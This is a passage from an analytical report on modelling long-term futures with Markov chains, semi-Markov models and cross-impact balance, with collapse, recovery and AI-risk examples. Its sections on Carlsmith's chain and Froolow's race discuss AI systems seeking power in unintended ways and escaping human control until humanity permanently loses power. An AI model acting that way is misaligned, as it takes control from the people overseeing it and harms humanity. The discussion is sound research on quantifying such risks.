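| Chance of eventually becoming interstellar, starting from | Simple | Full, pessimistic | Full, optimistic | Full, Denkenberger |
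|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 52% | 38% | 70% | 62% |
| Preindustrial, after a collapse | 23% | 22% | 59% | 45% |
| Industrial, after a collapse | 27% | 25% | 69% | 57% |
| Multiplanetary | 78% | 57% | 72% | 73% |
| Cost of a fall to preindustrial, as a share of the cost of extinction | 56% | 44% | 17% | 27% |

The tools exist to make the comparison in the last row. Arepo argues that a funder who spends only on preventing extinction implicitly assumes that smaller catastrophes do little lasting harm or are too hard to prevent. If a fall to preindustrial life is 56% as bad as extinction, work that prevents such a fall is worth more than equally effective work against extinction whenever the fall is at least twice as likely. If it is 17% as bad, the fall would have to be about six times as likely. The figures don't support a firm choice between these views, but funders can use them to identify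 which beliefs about recovery they need to debate.

### Ten futures over a thousand years

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, asked how much of the next thousand years a technological civilisation would spend in working order. They used ten scenarios from a 2024 study with the same main title. That study makes no claim about which scenario is most likely. The scenarios include Big Brother is Watching, a dictatorship struggling with scarce resources; Golden Age, an equal society with plenty; and Sword of Damocles, a high-technology world prone to cascading failures.

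Each simulated year, an active civilisation gains a fixed amount of technology and uses a fixed amount of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or when a random draw falls below its hazard rate, the constant yearly chance of an external disaster. A collapse destroys part of its technology and empties the stock of resources. After a dormant period, usually of several decades, the stock returns to a set fraction of its original size and growth resumes. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times, varying most of the inputs slightly from run to run.

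Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed at least once in every run. Big Brother averaged nearly ten collapses and Sword of Damocles about 4.5, while the Transhumanism scenario avoided collapse in roughly two-thirds of runs. Civilisations were active for 38% of the thousand years in Living with the Land, a low-impact farming society, and for up to 100% in Golden Age and Out of Eden.

Much of the pattern in these results follows from the inputs. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after about 240 years. It then lies dormant for about 100 years, recovers 60 units and uses them up in 24. Repeating that cycle gives an active share close to the reported 38%. Golden Age and Out of Eden use no resources and have a hazard rate of zero, so they could not have collapsed.

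Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilisation's long-term fate is "less a matter of luck than of design", but they removed luck from five of their ten scenarios by setting the hazard rate to zero. *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, a Universe Today article on the study, describes background hazards such as asteroid strikes as equal across the scenarios, but the paper sets the rate separately for each, up to 0.5% a year.

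Their better evidence comes from changing one input at a time in the seven scenarios that always collapse. The speed at which a civilisation uses resources and the fraction it recovers after a collapse usually mattered most. In Sword of Damocles, where outside disasters cause most collapses, the hazard rate mattered more. These tests capped the hazard rate at 0.5% a year, and a wider range would have made chance more important. They acknowledge that their assumptions about collapse and recovery are not based on observation, so the results show how the scenarios behave under those assumptions and are not a forecast for a real society.

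The model tracks how much of its resources a civilisation has used, but not how many times it has collapsed. Living with the Land recovers 60 units after its sixth collapse, just as it did after its first. Each run also keeps the same scenario for the full thousand years, so Big Brother can collapse ten times and recover as Big Brother each time.

### Where constant odds fail

Constant yearly odds determine how likely a state is to last any given number of years. In the three-state example, a slowdown lasts five years on average, but the most likely length is one year, and 11% of slowdowns last more than ten. A constant chance of leaving may be reasonable if progress depends on an unpredictable discovery. It is a poor fit for a slowdown caused by a shortage of computer chips that ends when new factories open, because such a slowdown has a typical length. The hospital model has a similar flaw,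 since patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die than those who fell ill yesterday.

The assumption also rules out learning. A world in its fourth slowdown has the same odds as one in its first, whatever its governments and companies learned from the earlier ones. If the modeller treats an uncertain rate as known, the model also leaves out what observers learn as time passes. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of striking this century. At a constant rate, it has a 65% chance of striking within a thousand years. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is severe, with a 50% chance of striking in any century, and an 80% chance that it is imaginary. The risk this century is still 10%, but the risk over a thousand years is only about 20%, because each century without a strike makes it more likely that the danger was never real.

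Advanced AI is hard to fit into models of repeated collapse. Arepo points out that nuclear weapons could threaten every rebuilt civilisation in much the same way, whereas artificial general intelligence would probably lead quickly to extinction, lasting security, or ordinary life with a powerful new tool. A civilisation that survived its arrival would then face much less danger from it, even if it collapsed and rebuilt. The first release of the calculators does not treat AI separately. Arepo proposes splitting all the states into those before and those after AI's development, and until that is done suggests raising the extinction risk only for the current time of perils.

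Modellers who use constant odds generally know these objections and have reasons for accepting them. Arepo calls the simple calculator a "blunt instrument" because the user must enter one average for all visits to a state, and the right average depends on the number of visits. Arepo still recommends it for comparing people who disagree strongly and for checking which option looks better, since it runs quickly in a web browser. Blanco and colleagues held each hazard rate fixed so that they could tell whether outside shocks or a society's own weaknesses caused its collapses. Constant odds are roughly accurate over a century for natural dangers such as asteroid strikes, but they are harder to defend for dangers that people create and that may grow with technology.

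A modeller with plenty of records can test the assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to logs of AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, with success and failure as the absorbing states. It then checks whether the present step alone predicts the next one well enough, and treats the chain's results as meaningful only if the logs pass. A modeller could apply the same check to the three AI states, but letting the next state depend on the states in the last two years would raise the number of free probabilities from 6 to 18, and there is only one history to estimate them from.

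Without such records, the odds rest on judgement. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, modelled an invented delivery business in which each stage of the work can run normally, fail slightly or fail badly. He assumed that AI makes small failures rarer but adds a new direct route to bad ones. The chance of a very large loss rose from 4% without AI to 11% with AI at every stage. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss, but in his Markov version the average rose from 39.6 to 43.9. It fell only when he used a different method that links continuous quantities such as delivery times. He suggests further research on chains whose odds change over time.

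## Letting the odds depend on history and on rival events

The easiest way to make a chain's odds change over time is to use a different transition matrix for each calendar year. If P_t is the matrix for year t, the next year's shares in each state are this year's shares multiplied by P_t. Health economists do this to allow for ageing. Alarid-Escudero, Krijkamp and colleagues (2021), in *A Tutorial on Time-Dependent Cohort State-Transition Models in R*, follow people from age 25 to 100 and replace the single risk of death with the risk for each age.

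The model still has the Markov property after this change. *MSGene*, a model of the lifetime risk of heart disease, uses yearly odds that vary with age, smoking and medication, but a patient's earlier states still have no effect on the next move. For AI, a calendar rule suits events with a known date. In the illustrative three-state example, a treaty might cut the yearly chance of moving from Continued to Take-off from 10% to 5% and expire after five years. The chance of being in Take-off is then 19.3% in year 5 and 42.3% in year 10, compared with 35.1% and 53.1% without the treaty.

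### Time spent in a state

A calendar rule gives every world the same odds in the same year, so it can't represent a slowdown that begins in 2028 in one world and 2033 in another. For that, the odds must depend on each world's present state and how long it has been there, as they do in a semi-Markov model. *A Tutorial on Markov Renewal and Semi-Markov Proportional Hazards Model* (2025) credits Weiss and Zelen with introducing such models to clinical trials, where the time a patient had spent in a state strongly affected what happened next.

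The Weibull curve, a common formula, gives the chance that a spell in a state lasts longer than t years as e^(−(t/b)^k). The number b sets the typical length of a spell. The odds of leaving stay constant if k is 1, rise with time if k is larger, and fall if it is smaller. Alarid-Escudero and colleagues use a k of 1.10 for the move from mild to severe illness, so the risk rises slowly the longer a patient has been ill.

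This formula can describe the slowdown caused by a chip shortage better than constant odds did. With k at 4 and b at 5.5 years, slowdowns still last five years on average, but about 90% last between three and eight years. Almost none last more than ten years, compared with 11% under constant odds. A k below 1 would suit a country run by AI, if the chance of reversal shrinks the longer AI rule lasts.

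### Years of progress that add up

Odds can also depend on a quantity that accumulates over a whole path. In the next version of the three-state example, the chance of Take-off is 4% in the first year a world spends in Continued and rises by 4 percentage points with each further year there. The chance of falling to Slowed stays at 10%, and a slowed world still has a 20% chance of returning to Continued each year. The count of years in Continued resumes after a slowdown, so a world that slowed after three years there has a 16% chance of Take-off in its first year back. This rule assumes that research results accumulate and that a slowdown doesn't erase them. All these numbers are illustrative.

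In year 1, 4% of worlds take off. The 86% still in Continued face an 8% chance of take-off in year 2, which adds 6.9 points and brings the total to 10.9%. In year 3, about 70.5% of worlds have had two uninterrupted years of progress and face a 12% chance. Another 2% slowed in year 1, returned to Continued in year 2 and face an 8% chance. The two groups together bring the total to 19.5%.

The share of worlds that have reached Take-off is 38.1% in year 5 and 70.7% in year 10. Constant odds give 24.6%, 35.1% and 53.1% in the same three years. Rising odds make Take-off less likely for the first four years and much more likely later, and half of all worlds reach it by year 7 instead of year 9. In year 5 the two versions differ by only three points, a gap that would be hard to detect from a single real history.

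Among worlds that have not yet reached Take-off, the chance of entering it climbs from 4% in year 1 to about 14% in years 7 and 8. It then falls slightly, because most worlds with the longest runs of progress have already entered Take-off and many of those left are in Slowed. The rule also fails in a world's 23rd year in Continued, when a 92% chance of Take-off and a 10% chance of slowing would add up to more than 100%, so a longer simulation needs a cap on these probabilities.

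A threshold rule changes the odds abruptly. For example, Take-off might be impossible until a world has accumulated three years of Continued, and then have a 20% chance each further year. A modeller might choose such a rule if they think AI must reach a minimum level before Take-off can happen.

| Chance of moving from Continued to Take-off (illustrative) | In Take-off by year 3 | By year 5 | By year 10 | States needed for ten years |
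|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 24.6% | 35.1% | 53.1% | 3 |
| 5% for five calendar years, then 10% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 42.3% | 3 |
| 4% times the years in the present spell of Continued | 19.4% | 37.2% | 64.8% | 12 |
| 4% times all the years ever spent in Continued | 19.5% | 38.1% | 70.7% | 20 |
| 0% in the first three years spent in Continued, then 20% | 0% | 25.8% | 58.4% | 8 |

In the third row, the count restarts at one after every slowdown. This suits cases where a slowdown undoes whatever was raising the odds, such as an investment boom. Restarting the count makes little difference in the first five years, but the difference reaches about six points by year ten. If an expert says only that the odds rise with time, the modeller can't tell which of these rules to use.

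### Counters and what they cost

The rising-odds versions have the Markov property if Continued is divided into numbered states, one for each year spent there. A world in "Continued, year 3" then has a 12% chance of Take-off whatever else happened to it. Arepo does the same for civilisations by counting past collapses.

Health economists call these numbered copies tunnel states, because a patient spends one period in each, then moves to the next or leaves. If one state needs numbering, Alarid-Escudero and colleagues give the total as the original number of states plus the number of tunnel states, minus one. For three states and ten years of Continued, that is 3 + 10 − 1 = 12. The cumulative version needs more, because Slowed must also be numbered to keep the count. It has 20 states, made up of ten copies of Continued, nine of Slowed, and Take-off.

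A general matrix for 20 states has 380 free probabilities, but the modeller doesn't have to supply them one by one, because a single rule, 4% times n, fills in all the new ones. The rising-odds example therefore has no more inputs than the constant one. The larger burden is computation and checking, which multiply with every new counter. Adding a count from one to ten of some other quantity, such as safety research, could turn the 19 numbered states into 190. Alarid-Escudero and colleagues warn of this "state explosion" and therefore advise modellers to try a calendar rule first.

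*On the Use of Markov Models in Pharmacoeconomics* shows one way to limit the number of copies of a state. In its example, patients with severe dengue fever become more likely to improve over the first two periods, after which the odds stay level and no more copies are needed. The paper adds that time-varying probabilities could have given the same results. That is true if all the patients fall ill at the same time, but probabilities tied to the calendar would be wrong for anyone who fell ill later.

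The alternative is to store the history outside the matrix. Cao, Buskens and colleagues argue in *Continuous-Time Semi-Markov Models in Health Economic Decision Making* that a semi-Markov model is often smaller and easier to understand than a standard one with many extra states, using the care of heart-failure patients as an example. A Monte Carlo simulation also avoids an explosion in the number of states, since it can track totals outside the matrix. Numbered states suit quantities with few values, and *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data* gives each possible value of a changing quantity its own state. A stored total is simpler for a quantity such as accumulated computing power, which can take any value.

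### Carlsmith's chain

History also matters when one event can prevent another. Much of the quantitative debate about catastrophe from AI leaves this out because it relies on a model whose only date is a deadline. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened.

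| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan strategically and outperform the best humans at powerful tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
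| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Leaving out the first step gives the risk if such AI is possible, which is about 8% on the original figures.

Carlsmith cautions readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so set the probabilities of later steps too low. Adding steps also tends to lower the product, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, so the product is a lower limit.

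In this report's terms, the chain is a transition model with a single path to catastrophe. Each failed step sends the world to an absorbing state in which AI causes no catastrophe of this kind. The chain doesn't include when each step happens, so it can't show whether something else happened first.

### Froolow's race

Froolow, a health-economics modeller who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name, changed this in *The Race to the End of Humanity* (2023), an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Froolow compares Carlsmith's model to a runner alone on a track, where the only question is whether the runner clears every hurdle. But humanity can be destroyed only once, and a method that made AI safe would end the danger from AI, so the outcome depends on which event happens first.

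In the model, three events compete to happen first. One is a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control, which follows Carlsmith's steps. Another is a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Froolow counts only a solution that reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero. The third is any other catastrophe, including a pandemic, an asteroid impact, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone else.

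For each simulated world, Froolow's model first draws at random whether AI clears each hurdle, using the average survey answers as fixed probabilities. It then picks a date for each stage at random from the dates respondents gave. The event that comes first decides the outcome, and Froolow repeats the simulation thousands of times. Only the timing is new, because Froolow wanted to show that the model's structure alone could change the result.

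The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 9.8% without rival events in the model and 6.7% with them. In roughly a third of the worlds where AI would otherwise cause a catastrophe, a rival event happens first. Froolow notes that quite a lot of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or global dictatorship.

The median date in the survey was 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe, depending on how the question was worded, and 2060 for alignment. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would arrive a few years too late in every world. But if the dates vary between worlds, alignment sometimes comes first. With average dates of 2056 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, and a standard deviation of 15 years for each (an invented figure), a rough calculation puts alignment first in about 43% of worlds.

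Froolow also ran the model with a fixed date for the invention of AI. Moving that date from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of out-of-control catastrophe, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though Froolow doubts that the model is good enough to support this figure. The same runs show that rival events matter less for people who expect catastrophe soon, because those events have little time to happen first. The survey dates from 2022, so the correction should be smaller than a third for anyone who has since moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

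One sentence in the post mistakenly describes the result as "an approximate 30% increase" in risk. The risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, a decrease of about 32%, and the summary at the top of the post correctly calls it a reduction.

Froolow lists several ways in which the model is worse than Carlsmith's. Progress on alignment may depend on money or expertise rather than time, and alignment may come in several stages. Governments may respond to danger by speeding up or slowing down research. Neither model handles this, but Carlsmith's leaves out timing and so can't give a misleading answer about it. The race is also more complicated than the model allows. Froolow worries that the model could be "simple, compelling and wrong", and concedes that textbooks advise against forcing dates into a decision tree. A simulation that followed individual worlds through time would have been better.

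### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Treating alignment as a single event could make its estimated chance of coming before catastrophe too high or too low. If each occurs at a constant rate and takes 30 years on average, alignment comes first 50% of the time. If alignment instead needs three breakthroughs in a row, each taking ten years on average, its average date is unchanged but it comes first only 42% of the time, because very early success is much less likely. If each breakthrough also removes a third of the original yearly risk of catastrophe, alignment comes first 55% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that adding stages lowers alignment's odds if partial solutions give no protection, and can raise those odds if partial solutions reduce the risk.

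Froolow explored a variant in which researchers could also prevent catastrophe by finding a reliable test for whether an AI is aligned before anyone gives it dangerous power. The risk fell further, and Froolow guesses that a convincing multi-stage account could halve it again. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead treats alignment as an amount of work. It places the problem on a scale proposed by the AI researcher Chris Olah, and calibrates the scale partly by estimating how much work it took to make steam engines safe. A simulation would track the total work done so far and lower the yearly risk as that total grows.

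The survey is weaker evidence than the comparison of 9.8% with 6.7% suggests. According to Froolow's companion essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, 42 people answered, of whom 14 called themselves experts. Respondents disagreed about what "alignment" meant. Some assumed that no other catastrophe would come first, while others allowed for the possibility. A model in which catastrophes compete to happen first therefore counts the rival catastrophes twice for respondents who had already allowed for them. About 20% of answers, or roughly eight people, put alignment strictly before catastrophe.

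The same answers also give very different starting points. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives an 18.7% chance of out-of-control catastrophe once AI exists. When asked for the figure directly, respondents gave 23.2% on average and the experts gave 39.1%. The companion essay's headline figure is 1.6%, because Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to low estimates. Each of these figures is further from 9.8% than 6.7% is, so the choice of summary affects the estimate more than the race does.

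Commenters on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued about that choice. One pointed out that someone who thinks a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and can't tell which, should act as if the chance were 25%, whereas the geometric method gives about 9%. Using ordinary averaging, the commenter calculated the essay's result as 9.65%. Another called the data "essentially a glorified survey of rationalists", meaning members of the online communities where Froolow recruited respondents. Froolow replied that the spread of possible risks mattered more than any average.

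The model picks each date separately, so a simulated world can combine one respondent's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe. Real dates probably move together, because AI that speeds up research would bring both forward. In the rough calculation above, a correlation of 0.8 between the two dates reduces the share of worlds in which alignment comes first from 43% to 34%. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests that alignment may come first even less often. It forecasts that automation will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecast is tentative, as its author spent about a week on it and warns that the underlying model is highly uncertain.

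Froolow took the idea of comparing two dates to see which comes first from *Safety timelines*, a post by Apart Research. The post has the same difficulty in a simpler form. It assumes that alignment will be solved around 2037, give or take ten years, and compares this with a public forecast for a weak form of AGI. Alignment comes first in 58.73% of draws. The 2037 date came from the few people at a meeting of fourteen who offered one, and the post says that its bell curve is for illustration only. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, the same curve would put alignment first only 24% of the time.

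The post then discounts the average risk estimate of 24 researchers, 28.73%, by the chance that alignment comes first and works. It puts the chance of alignment working at 90% if a solution exists. The discount would reduce the risk to about 13.5%. But the post acknowledges in a footnote that many such estimates already assume that safety research exists. A researcher who said 29% may already have allowed for alignment work sometimes succeeding, in which case the discount counts that success twice.

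Carlsmith's numbers are open to the same objection. The 40% for the third step allows for fifty years of research progress, and the 65% for the fourth allows for warnings that people might heed. Froolow's survey copied these steps but left out the 2070 deadline and asked about dates separately. Its respondents may therefore have included some chance of timely alignment in their probabilities, which the race then subtracted again. If so, the true correction is smaller than a third, and finding out how much smaller would require asking the questions again.

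The post received few replies. One commenter objected to Froolow's use of "s-risk" for a permanent dictatorship, since people who study such risks use the term for suffering on a vast scale. Another agreed that analysts should describe the structure of their models more openly, but neither tested Froolow's numbers. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by a separate group, also starts from Carlsmith's report but addresses the uncertainty by using probability distributions. Froolow recommends a post by Soares that reverses the structure, so that catastrophe happens unless several things go right. The post gives no probabilities for those things, so it can't be compared numerically with the other two models.

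The race model also ignores how one event can change the timing of another. It fixes each world's dates at the start, so a near-disaster in 2035 cannot speed up alignment. In an invented example, a catastrophe takes two stages averaging 15 years each, with a visible disaster at the end of the first, and alignment takes 30 years on average. If the disaster doesn't change the pace of alignment research, catastrophe comes first in 44% of worlds. That falls to 27% if the disaster frightens governments into tripling the pace, and rises to 53% if it sets off an arms race that halves the pace. A simulation in which the odds depend on the present state can represent either response.

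## Deriving the changes from how factors influence one another

Since the 1960s, modellers have let one event change the probabilities of others. Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, trace the idea to Future, a game Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to determine whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

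Experts find it hard to supply such probabilities without contradicting themselves. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, uses scores instead. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives its mathematics. Experts describe the world as a set of factors, such as the pace of AI progress and the strictness of AI regulation, and give each factor a few possible conditions. They then score how strongly each condition of one factor favours or hinders each condition of another, usually from −3 to +3. These scores form the cross-impact matrix. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes using the method on a larger scale, with whole global systems as the factors.

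For six factors with two conditions each, a transition matrix has 4,032 free probabilities, while a cross-impact matrix has 120 scores, four for each of the 30 ordered pairs of factors. The cross-impact method needs fewer numbers because it assumes that the influences on a factor add up. Weimer-Jehle proves that the method can still represent any system with a finite number of states, but the modeller may have to add factors, which makes the matrix larger.

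### Scores, consistency and the next scenario

In this method, a scenario assigns one condition to each factor. Let z_i be the present condition of factor i, and let C_ij(k, l) be the score that condition k of factor i gives to condition l of factor j. The total score for condition l of factor j is then θ_j(l) = Σ C_ij(z_i, l), summed over every factor i other than j. A scenario is consistent if no factor has a condition with a higher total score than its present one, so that θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l) for every factor j and every condition l.

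Weimer-Jehle's example has five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so when she agrees he gets +3 for agreeing and −3 for disagreeing. He also listens to Max, whose disagreement gives him −2 for agreeing and +2 for disagreeing. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, Tom's totals are +1 for agreeing, 0 for indifference and −1 for disagreeing. A scenario in which they take these positions and Tom is indifferent is inconsistent, because his total is highest for agreeing.

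To find the next scenario, the modeller moves the inconsistent factors to their highest-scoring conditions. That often makes other factors inconsistent, so the modeller repeats the step. Because the number of scenarios is finite and each has only one successor, for any cross-impact matrix the sequence eventually returns to a scenario it has already visited. It then either stays at a fixed point, a scenario that is its own successor, or repeats a cycle of two or more scenarios.

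Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions in Weimer-Jehle's example are consistent. In one, all five people are indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree and everyone else disagrees. One starting scenario takes five steps to reach the second combination, and several people change their minds on the way.

### Fast progress and strict rules

An example with two factors and invented scores shows both outcomes. Progress is fast or slow, and rules are loose or strict. Fast progress alarms people and makes strict rules more likely, while slow progress reassures them and makes loose rules more likely. Strict rules slow progress, and loose rules speed it up.

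| Present condition | Score for loose rules | Score for strict rules | Score for fast progress | Score for slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | −2 | +2 | | |
| Slow progress | +1 | −1 | | |
| Loose rules | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strict rules | | | −2 | +2 |

Suppose the world starts with fast progress and loose rules. Loose rules favour fast progress, so progress stays fast, but fast progress favours strict rules by +2 to −2, so the rules tighten. Strict rules favour slow progress by +2 to −2, so progress slows. Slow progress then favours loose rules by +1 to −1, so the rules relax. Loose rules bring back fast progress, and the world returns to its starting point after four steps. None of the four scenarios is consistent, so the world keeps cycling through them.

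Now suppose slow progress favours strict rules by +1 to −1, perhaps because governments use the quieter years to write better laws. The first two steps are the same, but the scenario then stays at slow progress and strict rules, because each now favours the other. All four starting points lead there. The endless cycle becomes a permanent slowdown because one judgement, about how people react to slow progress, has changed sign.

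The size of the scores matters less than their sign. Doubling every score in the table gives the same cycle, and Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores for influences on one factor by the same positive number never changes which scenarios are consistent. A score of +2 therefore doesn't mean that a change happens twice as fast as with +1. The table doesn't show how long a step takes, so the modeller has to decide how many steps fit into a year. With four steps per simulated period, a world in the cycle above would be back at fast progress and loose rules at the end of every period, and would seem never to change.

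The order in which factors react can matter too. Suppose that fast progress and loose rules favour each other, and so do slow progress and strict rules. A world that starts with fast progress and strict rules has two inconsistent factors. If progress changes first, the world settles at slow progress and strict rules. If the rules change first, it settles at fast progress and loose rules. If both change at once, it moves to slow progress and loose rules, then back to fast progress and strict rules, and repeats this cycle forever.

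Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for choosing which factors to change. The usual rule changes every inconsistent factor at once. The second does the same but moves each factor only to a neighbouring condition. The third changes only the most inconsistent factor, and the fourth changes the first inconsistent factor on a list ordered from quickest to slowest to react. All four lead to the same fixed points, but the cycles can differ, as can the number of starting points that lead to each result. If an expert on AI policy is sure that companies react faster than parliaments, the fourth rule suits the problem best.

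### Putting the steps on a calendar

The plain method is a transition matrix in which every row has a single entry of 100%, so two worlds in the same scenario always have the same future. A modeller who wants a spread of paths has to add randomness from outside the method. Scenarios also need dates, and Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, reviews earlier attempts to add them. In one, by Vögele and colleagues, analysts find the consistent scenarios for the first period, then draw up a new table for the next period if a factor has crossed a threshold. This produces a branching tree, but the analysts cannot tell in advance which tables they will need, so they may have to go back to the experts several times.

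Zhao suggests drawing up one table for each period at the start. Analysts find the consistent scenarios in each table, pick the one reached from the most starting points, and join the picks into a chain. This takes less of the experts' time, but each period's scenario depends only on that period's table, not on the previous scenario. Zhao acknowledges that with symmetrical scores the chain could jump from an extremely good scenario to an extremely bad one in the next period, and suggests correcting this with weights set by hand or by expert vote. The method also discards cycles, so it would return nothing for the first version of the two-factor example.

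Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, starts each period from the previous period's scenario, so every run produces a connected path. The paper, which is not peer-reviewed, simulates Germany's move away from fossil fuels in six periods from 2025 to 2050. It uses 15 factors, including policy stringency, grid development and the availability of investment, each with three possible conditions. That makes about 14 million scenarios, too many for a transition matrix, but the cross-impact matrix has only 1,890 scores.

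Within a period, Ross's model changes the most inconsistent factor, then the next, and stops after seven changes even if some factors are still inconsistent. Most starting points lead to the same fixed point, with emissions on course for net zero, a strong grid and high investment. Without the limit of seven changes, most periods would end there and the paths would look much alike.

Because the model can stop early, Ross measures how far each scenario is from being consistent. A factor's margin is the score of its present condition minus the score of the best alternative, and a scenario's margin is the lowest margin among its factors. A path's "disequilibrium burden" is the sum, over all periods, of the amounts by which the scenario margins fall below zero. In the two-factor cycle, the margins of the four scenarios are −4, −4, −2 and −2, so a path that spends one period in each has a burden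 of 12.

### Regimes, shocks and widening uncertainty

A regime in Ross's model is a named version of the influence table. The two versions of the progress-and-rules example could be two regimes, one in which governments relax when progress slows and one in which they don't. Ross's method lets a world switch regime partway through a run, depending on its current scenario and its past. For example, a world could cycle between strict and loose rules for a decade, switch regime after a serious accident, and settle at slow progress with strict rules. In the illustration, however, each run keeps one regime from 2025 to 2050, much as older studies keep one scenario.

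The model includes chance in three ways. Structural shocks add random amounts to the scores in the table, which changes the influences for a period. Dynamic shocks add random amounts to the total scores when the model chooses each factor's next condition, and part of each shock carries over into the next period. Ross can also redraw the whole table in every period from a range around the experts' scores that widens over time. The paper combines these methods in four types of run.

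| Type of run | Influence table | Shocks | What it explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disequilibrium | One | Structural, 4.5 times as strong in 2030 | The effect of a single bad period |
| Extremes | Three, one per regime | Structural, with a different strength in each regime | Different views of how the world works |
| Unexpected | Redrawn each period from a widening range | Structural and dynamic | Rare results that the experts' central scores would hide |
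| Exogenous | One | Structural and dynamic | A baseline of ordinary disturbances |

Ross separates them because many studies show one central path with a band around it, and readers can't tell whether the band comes from shocks, rival views of the world or doubt about the influences. The separation is incomplete in practice. The three regimes in the extremes runs differ in both their tables and the strength of their shocks, so a gap between their results could come from either. Ross says this and treats all comparisons between the four types as qualitative.

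The regime tables also differ less than their names suggest. Ross made them by multiplying scores in the baseline table, without asking for new judgements. The "stress" table, for example, cuts every score for an influence on grid development by 15%. Weimer-Jehle's result implies that this cut alone cannot change which scenarios are consistent, though it makes the grid more sensitive to random shocks. More importantly, the table also halves the scores that favour a strong grid, high investment and net-zero emissions.

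### A panel of simulated experts

The baseline scores came from an AI model. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which is not peer-reviewed, Ross and Ross (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview play five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. The simulated experts chose the 15 factors and their conditions, then agreed on a score for every cell of the table and a confidence level from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required one answer on each item. Such scores can also come from surveys of human experts or estimates from data.

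Confidence determined how much each score varied between runs, with standard deviations ranging from 0.2 for the highest confidence to 1.5 for the lowest. The panel also agreed that this spread should grow by half between 2025 and 2050. Ross and Ross then ran 10,000 simulated paths, and the share on course for net zero rose over time.

Some factors in these runs do not follow the scores. The panel gave policy stringency and public acceptance fixed odds of staying the same or shifting by one or two conditions between periods, which puts a small transition matrix inside the cross-impact model. In the path that a second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, chose as the best compromise, policy stays at medium strictness until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045, and public acceptance falls at the end. Both changes come from random draws, but a reader of the story might assume that something in it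 caused them.

The stakeholder panel also had instructions to prefer paths that reach net zero by 2050, and had to justify choosing any other. This is reasonable for a study of how Germany might meet its target, but it means the chosen path is not evidence that Germany will meet it.

Ross and Ross stress the savings in time and money, and they kept more than 250,000 words of transcript so that anyone can check how the panel reached each score. Readers can use the model's stated reasons to find mistakes, but the reasons don't show that the scores are right. Ross and Ross report no comparison with a panel of human experts. One model played all five experts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people with different training. The model also rated its own confidence. Ross and Ross mention the possibility of using different models as the experts, which would help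 if those models made different mistakes.

Their caveats concern the storyline more than the scores. A scenario can pass the consistency test and still tell an implausible story, and any such implausibility carries through to the final numbers unless a person intervenes. They suggest that human experts could check or override the panel at each stage.

### What the decarbonisation runs found

Ross ran each type of simulation 500 times from the same start, with every factor in its middle condition. With every type, the share of worlds on course for net zero rises sharply in 2030. Ross attributes this to the shared starting point and to the baseline table, which pulls most worlds towards the same fixed point.

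Even under the stress table, only 14 of 500 worlds (2.8%) end with high emissions. By the statistical interval Ross uses, sampling error alone means the share could be between about 1.4% and 5.4%. Ross calls these runs unexpected because their result occurs in fewer than 15% of runs, a threshold Ross describes as a convention.

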